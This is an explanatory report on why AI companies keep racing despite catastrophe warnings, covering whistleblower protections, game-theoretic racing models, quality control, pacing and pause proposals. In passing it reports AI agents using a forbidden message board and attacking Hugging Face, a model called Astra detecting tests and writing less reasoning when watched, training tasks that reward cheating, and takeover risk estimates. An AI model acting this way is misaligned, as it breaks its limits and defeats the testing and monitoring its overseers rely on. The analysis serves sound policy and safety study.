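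The absence of complaints from people who left OpenAI between 2019 and early 2024 is therefore almost worthless as evidence. Former employees have been freer to speak since then, but they still have to keep trade secrets. Much of their testimony is general, perhaps partly because the test results and internal messages that would prove their claims are usually confidential. Equity also still gives people a reason to stay quiet. IBTimes UK noted that Anthropic's shares first traded below their offer price on the day of the Axios report. The report may not have caused the fall, but employees who owned shares could see what bad publicity might cost them.

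In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and accept open criticism. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

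### Three dismissals and a new law

By early October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Bot Mutiny, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that they were dismissed for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and Mint reports that it was for policy violations. Neither links the dismissals to Robinson's resignation.

An AI company has good reason to punish leaks, since leaking a training method or an unfixed security flaw could do real damage. But a company that wanted to silence critics could give the same reason. To judge OpenAI's motive, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI also punishes leaks that flatter it.

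A similar dispute from 2024 remains unresolved. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak. He said he had sent outside researchers only a planning document with nothing sensitive in it, and that managers had earlier reprimanded him for giving the board a memo about weak security. Even if the three 2026 dismissals were justified, they may have made other staff more hesitant to talk to outsiders.

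California's frontier AI law, SB 53, partly meets the requests in the 2024 letter. Since January 2026, it has barred developers from punishing or contractually silencing certain employees who report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

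Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and inform officers and directors every quarter. Warnings could then reach a board without relying on the chief executive to pass them on.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson might have qualified, but Coxon, who researched training methods, probably would not. The law also does not protect employees who go to a journalist or post on X, although the letter called for such protection when other channels fail. California's general whistleblower law covers other staff, but only if they report suspected lawbreaking.

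SB 53's threshold for danger is also high. When OpenAI's responders found agents using a forbidden message board in June 2026, few of them could have said with confidence that this posed a specific danger to more than 50 lives. An employee who objected to letting the test continue might therefore have had no protection under the law.

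## Why do companies that fear catastrophe keep building?

Executives who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe give four main reasons for building it anyway. They say the benefits will be enormous, less careful companies would otherwise take the lead, researchers need advanced models to learn how to make them safe, and China must not get ahead. Each reason has some merit, but none requires the industry to move as fast as it does. Much of that speed comes from competition, because a company keeps much of the gain from being first but would bear only a small share of the losses from a catastrophe.

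Some executives say they would rather go slower. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange.

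### The benefits are worth some risk

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about medicine, more people will die if AI is delayed.

A rough calculation shows when this argument rules out delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then lead to 60 million deaths, the same number expected from a 0.75% chance of human extinction (0.0075 × 8 billion). The delay would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the danger above 10%, as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger does, could easily believe that a well-used year would reduce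 it by that much.

OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, according to Business Standard's *AI benefits warrant accepting some risks, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*. His examples were hacks, scams and other misuse. When Fortune asked him about a 10% chance of extinction, he called it unacceptable, according to Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year* (2026). The benefits, in his argument, therefore justify releasing models that criminals might misuse but not risking human extinction.

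### Someone else would build it anyway

Amodei argues that Anthropic makes the industry safer because rivals copy its safety techniques and compete with it for staff. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

The argument works only if rivals would soon reach the same abilities without Anthropic, and if Anthropic's example improves their conduct more than its competition speeds them up. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, but he measures neither effect. There are signs of both. Many companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, though governments had also asked for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since loosened some of their commitments and cited rivals as a reason.

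The argument that "someone else would build it" also depends on the number of serious rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. But very few of them could pay for a frontier training run. Alberto, who writes the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, each company's "someone else" is largely the other, and an agreement between them would make the argument much weaker.

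Transformer noted that DeepSeek's apparent failure to test v3.2 for safety strengthens the argument for American companies to cut corners too, since dangerous models would exist anyway. But when a careless competitor is several months behind, the leaders could use that time to be more careful without losing the lead.

### Safety research needs advanced models

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares research on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

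This was a reasonable argument for building today's models, but it is a weaker one for rushing to build the next ones. Researchers still have much to study in the current models, and Amodei himself now uses the point to argue for slowing down.

The argument also assumes that companies devote enough effort to safety to learn from what they build. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety work needs people more than chips, and a company can choose whether to classify a project as safety work. But Anthropic gave no figure for safety spending in its draft prospectus for potential shareholders. It described the work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear.

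### China must not get there first

President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. Amodei wants to slow down, but not so much that China overtakes the United States and its allies. He therefore also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

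This reasoning assumes that China is close behind, that a lead in AI would bring lasting power, and that the winner would control what it had built. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI grows powerful enough to outweigh those, he adds, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it.

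Faster American development may also make China speed up. Supporters of racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing makes an opponent more likely to race and that people may overestimate the rewards of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make the two countries more secretive and less able to cooperate on safety research. According to Alberto, China's Global Times treated Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It may therefore be hard to combine chip restrictions with an invitation to cooperate.

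Competition from China limits how long American companies can wait, but it doesn't explain why they race one another. If they are six months ahead of China, they could agree to spend some of that lead on safety.

### A bet that pays the company

Suppose a company can launch a powerful model now or spend another year making it safer. Launching now earns the company an extra $50 billion and benefits society by $200 billion, including the company's share. It also adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost society $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The company can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth.

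| | Company | Society, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from launching now | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| Loss in a catastrophe | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected loss at 1% added risk | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| Net result | +$40 billion | −$800 billion |
| Highest added risk worth accepting | 5% | 0.2% |

The company captures a quarter of the gain but bears 1% of the loss. For any added risk between 0.2% and 5%, launching benefits the company but harms society. Its managers could therefore choose to launch even if they are careful and judge the danger correctly.

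Normally, liability and insurance help close this gap. If the company had to insure the full $100 trillion, a fair premium would be $1 trillion, and the company would wait. But no company can pay damages larger than its assets, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors have little reason to correct for this either. Mowshowitz remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

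Executives would die in an extinction too, so they have a strong personal reason for caution that the table leaves out. That reason is much weaker if they believe a rival would create the same danger anyway. Suppose they think nine-tenths of the added risk would exist without them. Society's expected loss from their launch then falls to $100 billion, and launching seems worthwhile. But the rival would presumably provide nine-tenths of the benefits as well, so the launch would add only $20 billion in benefits, which is less than the expected loss. The argument about rivals therefore justifies launching only if the company's model would replace a more dangerous one. Otherwise, it seems to work only when managers discount the harm and forget to discount the benefits.

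### The race to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed how teams that fully understand the danger can still cut back on safety. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

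A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is *ε*/*n*, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

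*εse*/*μ* = *ε*/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. For two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the safety level is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for four cases, all with *μ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
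|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them each make disaster more likely in all these cases. Disaster is also more likely when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities than when they know neither, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a possible remedy, in which the winner shares its gains so that losing matters less.

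The percentages are not forecasts, because the teams choose their safety level only once and can't respond to one another, while real companies can watch a rival for years and change course.

### What changes when rivals can respond

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each keep developing until they decide to stop for good. If the danger is high enough, each wants to stop provided the other does. When each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they are slow to learn that the other has stopped, or if each doubts that its rival is rational, they may race until disaster strikes. More openness doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm its rival's stop may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

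*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also allows firms to pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low. When it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, and a leader does better to wait for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models for a while, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

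These results partly reverse the warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice*. They probably fit AI companies better, because those companies compete repeatedly. They also suggest that companies race partly because some think the danger is small.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule might help. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that held all three to the pace that was best for them as a group would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%.

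Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the differences between results are more informative than the absolute figures. If every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. A lab that slowed down alone would reduce the risk much less than a rule binding every lab, because its rivals would slow down less than it did. These results depend on Gan's assumptions that safety knowledge accumulates over time and that the danger ends once the labs complete the transition.

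### A racing game with real people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on 338 people recruited online. Each played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player in the lead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

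A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this loss rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes a similar setback in an earlier theoretical model.

In a nine-round game with the 90% maximum, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright with a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 units. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7. A player therefore gains a lot from a small cut in safety, as long as the other player doesn't make one too.

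The main planned hypotheses failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the rival's last move best predicted a player's choice. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and depended on their own previous move.

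The experiment is only modest evidence about AI companies because the players risked small sums instead of other people's lives, and the most interesting results need to be tested again. But the results fit the common complaint that each company cuts corners because it sees the others doing so.

### Pressure from rivals and investors

In December 2025, OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3, Transformer reported. There is no public evidence that OpenAI shortened its safety tests as a result. That week OpenAI also wrote about researching how to "safely develop and deploy" AI capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more capable successors. After former employees objected, OpenAI added in a footnote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them.

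Anthropic began preparing for a stock market listing at about the same time. A private funding round then under way valued it at $300 billion, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the company was seeking a $2 trillion valuation. A valuation that high depends on investors expecting years of rapid growth.

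Anthropic's costs also make delay expensive. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that many of the company's infrastructure costs are fixed, while its customers mostly pay by usage. If customers left for a better model, Anthropic would lose revenue but still owe those fixed costs. One set of contracts with SpaceX's AI business will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

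But Anthropic could afford a delay of several months. Mowshowitz notes that it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to pay that SpaceX bill for more than three years. The pressure therefore comes mainly from rivals and from investors' expectations.

Anthropic is unusually frank about the danger in its prospectus, which it made public on 26 October. The prospectus warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risks fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

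However, as Mowshowitz reads the business plan in the same prospectus, Anthropic's core strategy is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Yet in September, Amodei had named recursive self-improvement as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will otherwise pace its work only if the whole industry does.

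Calls to slow down have not stopped product launches. Altman endorsed Amodei's essay the day it appeared, 12 September, and their companies both launched new models within two months. This was not strictly hypocritical, since Amodei had asked for slower progress rather than a halt, but customers would have noticed little difference in the pace of launches.

OpenAI put off its listing, and Altman told Fortune that safety made 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public". The delay may also have had a commercial reason, since OpenAI was already considering it in June, when SpaceX's shares were falling after its own listing. Going public would make it harder for Altman to keep his promise to tell investors "I'm sorry" if safety ever requires a decision "extremely against" their financial interest, a promise reported in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

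### Do the executives mean it?

Amodei worked on AI risks in 2016, years before he had a company to promote, and Anthropic employees have described executives who are more frightened in private than in public. Some critics believe Amodei's concern is genuine. One of them, Karpf (2026), thinks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it still "takes a back seat" to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay the listing.

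Others see these warnings as marketing, because saying that a product could overpower humanity also advertises its power. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that talk of extinction did Anthropic little harm for five years and helped it stand out. Amodei has said that safety brings in business, because companies want models they can control. But marketing doesn't easily explain why Anthropic published its own failures, such as the eleven months when some of its filters against biological weapons were off. Mowshowitz also found that the prospectus plays down the danger, which would be surprising if the warnings were meant to sell shares.

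Legal protection explains much of the prospectus. A company that warns investors about a risk is harder to sue if the harm occurs, so its lawyers have good reason to list everything. Anthropic often describes disasters as events that "could adversely affect our business", which is standard wording in a prospectus. But a company that thought extinction was a fantasy would have little reason to mention it, and legal caution doesn't explain the essays and interviews that came before the filing.

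Karpf also suspects that Amodei is seeking favourable regulation, arguing that all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, including rules requiring tests and audits that it already carries out. But Amodei also wants a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, which would restrict the strategy that Anthropic described to investors. Such a limit would restrict its rivals equally, however, and might help the current leaders stay ahead.

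These motives can coexist. An executive may sincerely fear AI, enjoy the publicity, follow a lawyer's advice and prefer rules that hurt competitors. Sincere fear does not guarantee caution, since every team modeled in *Racing to the Precipice* knows exactly how dangerous its choices are and cuts safety anyway.

Internal documents would be the best evidence of what executives believe. The risk estimates they give their boards should be at least as alarming as their essays if they are sincere, and calmer if the warnings are mainly marketing. One could test for a regulatory motive by checking whether a company supports rules that would cost it more than they cost its rivals, or broad liability for the harm its models cause. The clearest sign that fear of catastrophe can outweigh competitive pressure would be a company accepting a long delay while it was behind.

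## Is careful, quality-controlled development better than a pause?

Quality control works better than a pause for failures that engineers know how to find, such as a badly designed training task or a test computer with an open internet connection. It is not enough when a model may behave well only because it recognises a test, or when the first serious failure could be permanent. Nobody can yet show that a much more capable model is safe in those respects, so a company that held itself to the standards of nuclear power or aviation would sometimes have to stop training. Much of the dispute is about what a company should do when its evidence is inconclusive.

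| Position | What happens to training | Best argument |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative deployment | It continues, and the company releases models in steps | Real use exposes problems that testers miss |
| Engineering discipline | Each larger run needs approval based on evidence | Aviation and nuclear power became safer this way |
| Pacing | It continues, but capabilities grow more slowly | Safety research needs time to catch up |
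| Pause | It stops for more capable models | Nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people |

### Learning from releases

Supporters of iterative deployment argue that testers can't anticipate what millions of people will try, and that society adjusts more easily to frequent small changes than to one large one. A company that developed in secret for five years would discover its mistakes all at once, with a far more powerful model.

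Another argument for speed is defensive. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes a "defenders window", a limited period in which advanced AI can help people secure important systems before attackers have similar tools. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds this circular, since it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument is sound when the threat comes from criminals who will eventually get such models from somebody else, but it is much weaker when the dangerous model is the company's own.

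The attack on Hugging Face partly supports iterative deployment, which relies on learning from small failures. It did little damage and led several companies to change how they train their models. But most of the agents ran on a research model that no customer had used, and releasing a model in steps doesn't protect against what it does before release. David Robinson's objection also remains valid: trial and error produces larger failures as systems become more capable.

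### What quality control would involve

Amodei proposed aviation-style regulation of AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. According to the summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), outside testers would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block an unsafe release.

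Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design and the factory's production process, as well as testing the finished aircraft. The equivalent for AI would begin with a safety case before each training run larger than the last. In it, the company would state what new abilities it expects, how the model could do harm during training, what would prevent that harm, and which discoveries would invalidate the argument. The last item mattered in September, when OpenAI halted training after one of its assumptions failed.

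Redundant safeguards should not share a weakness. Using a computer with no physical connection to the internet is a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's honesty, so it complements monitoring better than a second monitor would.

Checks on training tasks are the part most like factory inspection. Suppose a company wants to be confident that fewer than 1% of its tasks reward cheating, and inspects 300 chosen at random. If the true rate were 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding no faulty tasks (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean sample of 300 is therefore fairly strong evidence, and a company that spends billions on computing can easily afford an inspection of that size. However, the inspectors must be able to recognise faulty tasks, and at Anthropic they sometimes failed to do so.

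Somebody on duty must also have the authority to stop the work. The company should decide in advance what would allow it to restart, because after a stop almost everyone involved wants to get back to work. Before OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July, reasonable criteria would have required staff to identify the agents' behaviour as well as the software flaw, show that the behaviour had stopped, and get approval from somebody who had read all the earlier reports.

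Aviation also uses pauses. After the second 737 Max crash, the US regulator grounded the aircraft for 20 months, until it had approved changes to the software and pilot training. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* uses Boeing as an example of self-regulation failing under competition, because pressure to catch up with Airbus led the company to hide the aircraft's limitations. It contrasts this with the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists did much to keep early DNA research from advancing faster than knowledge of its risks. Those scientists were also rivals, but they weren't competing for customers.

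### Where the tests stop working

Rare misbehaviour takes much more testing to rule out. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in a million tasks, a company would need about three million tests with no misbehaviour. Automated testing makes that possible, but it is harder to make the tests resemble real use closely enough that the model behaves the same way in both.

Quality control assumes that a product behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected, and an AI model may not. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers said somebody was reading. Even millions of clean tests would reveal little about what such a model does when it believes nobody is checking. Anthropic acknowledges the problem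 in its prospectus, calling it a "significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

Rodriguez adds that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had other evidence, including Astra's lower rate of breaking security restrictions. But a nuclear reactor normally stays off when its safety can't be determined, and that rule matters more than any nuclear safety paperwork a company might copy.

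Engineering discipline also relies on learning from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators examine the wreckage so that engineers can make later aircraft safer. This approach fails if the first accident can't be undone, for example if a model spreads copies of itself across the internet. It also fails if the next model arrives before anyone has understood the last one. According to CBS News, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that self-improving models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

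Amodei is more optimistic. In his November essay he rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like rolling dice, and says that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz calls this a theory of "operational excellence" and objects that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Amodei is surely right that choices affect the danger, as Anthropic's faulty training tasks demonstrated, but good choices may not be enough. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this in time.

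### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei writes that he rejected a pause in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the time while models were still weak. Two developments have since changed his mind.

He writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its successors. Figures from both leading companies support this. Kahn reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to *Anthropic calls for global coordination to pause frontier AI development* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026).

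Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents with no worse motives but greater capabilities could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

His plan has three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four ascending levels for that last step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement in between.

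The essay's most important claim is that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities "could greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong, if researchers use it to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express, Amodei would use that time for more reliable operations, alignment, longer testing and interpretability (the science of what happens inside a model).

Whether a year or two would be enough depends on the problem. Companies could almost certainly repair faulty training tasks and insecure test systems in that time, because they already know how. Nobody knows whether there is a dependable way to detect a deceptive model, or how long it would take to find. A slowdown may also delay safety research that relies on better AI. This is probably a smaller loss, since Pachocki himself doubts that AI-assisted safety work will advance as fast as capabilities could,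 according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, has objected that pacing amounts to "don't speed up a lot". If automated research would make progress four times as fast as in 2025, a rule that held it to twice the 2025 rate would count as pacing, but safety researchers would have half as much time for each new generation of models as in 2025. Amodei accepts that "progress will still seem fast". In November he called for legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which would at least rule out the most extreme acceleration.

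Anthropic's behaviour that autumn gave the objection some force. It released a new model, Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports the company's explanation that its call for a slower pace mainly concerned future models that could fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic did postpone its next large training run a few weeks later. But investors reading the prospectus would reasonably have concluded that the slower pace was a proposal for the industry and not the company's own plan.

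The staff petition of July 2026 had been even more modest. The signatories wanted the tools for pacing but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, a distinction Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, make a similar case for preparing now through measures that would have little downside if the danger proved exaggerated. Preparation is easy to support, partly because it postpones the question of when to slow down.

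### Pachocki's common limits

Pacing requires a way to measure how fast AI is advancing. Pachocki proposed using perplexity for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token (a word or fragment of a word) that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over a large sample of text the model has not seen, so a lower score is better.

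Raising e to the power of minus the score converts the score back into a typical probability for the correct token. The table shows these probabilities for the scores OpenAI published.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
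| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Not yet reached, but OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

Only ten percentage points separate the model behind the original ChatGPT from one that solves previously unsolved math problems. Pachocki writes that he does not know which abilities will appear in the next range, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and are becoming less reliable. Developers would then set a new limit and milestone. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published "in awhile". The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out that Pachocki named neither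 the first limit nor a date.

The proposal is better than a general promise to be careful because it makes further development depend on an achievement in safety research. It would also apply before the company knows what a model can do, which is useful because models' abilities keep surprising their developers.

But the measure has serious weaknesses. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800. If the first divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,250, their scores are 0.80 and 0.64, and the second appears to have passed the dangerous range already. Dividing the total loss by the length of the raw text instead would fix this. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work,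 suggested companies may need to do so, and published the score of a Microsoft model in support of OpenAI's initiative.

Perplexity measures only pretraining, and this problem is harder to fix. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from training after pretraining, including the shift to models that reason at length. A limit set just beyond GPT-5.2's score would have allowed all of that progress, so the proposal needs the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions.

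In a reply to Manheim, Zach Stein-Perlman added that a developer could worsen a model's perplexity while barely affecting its useful abilities. He also argued that companies would keep discovering better training methods while they waited at the limit, so progress could resume with a jump. He would prefer caps on computing power, or a mandatory delay before a company uses a new model. Both are easier to define than a level of intelligence, and Anthropic is already trying the delay on a small scale.

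### The case for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause, and no leading developer paused.

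The letter's signatories had an answer to Amodei's question about what to do with the time. They wanted developers and independent experts to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors to check them. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still calling for such rules. Amodei may be right that the models of 2023 were too weak for much alignment research, but it was not too early to start building institutions to write and check the rules, and three extra years for that work would have been useful.

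Later campaigns set conditions instead of a length of time. In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The ban might never end, so it goes further than the 2023 letter in that respect, but it would not restrict most AI development.

Manheim wants all training to stop until developers agree on rules, because the risk is high and nobody knows how large it is. Some of the AI company employees who spoke to Axios in November also wanted training to stop. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that every plan except not building superintelligence either hands control to AI or is at least as dangerous as doing so. Boaz Barak of OpenAI proposes having well-behaved AI systems keep dangerous ones in check, but Mowshowitz notes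 that this would itself need a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know a good way to set.

Paul Christiano comes close to this position without asking for an indefinite halt. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance to slow down sharply later. This is a good argument for acting before the danger is certain, because a company that has never stopped a profitable project will find it difficult to learn how in an emergency.

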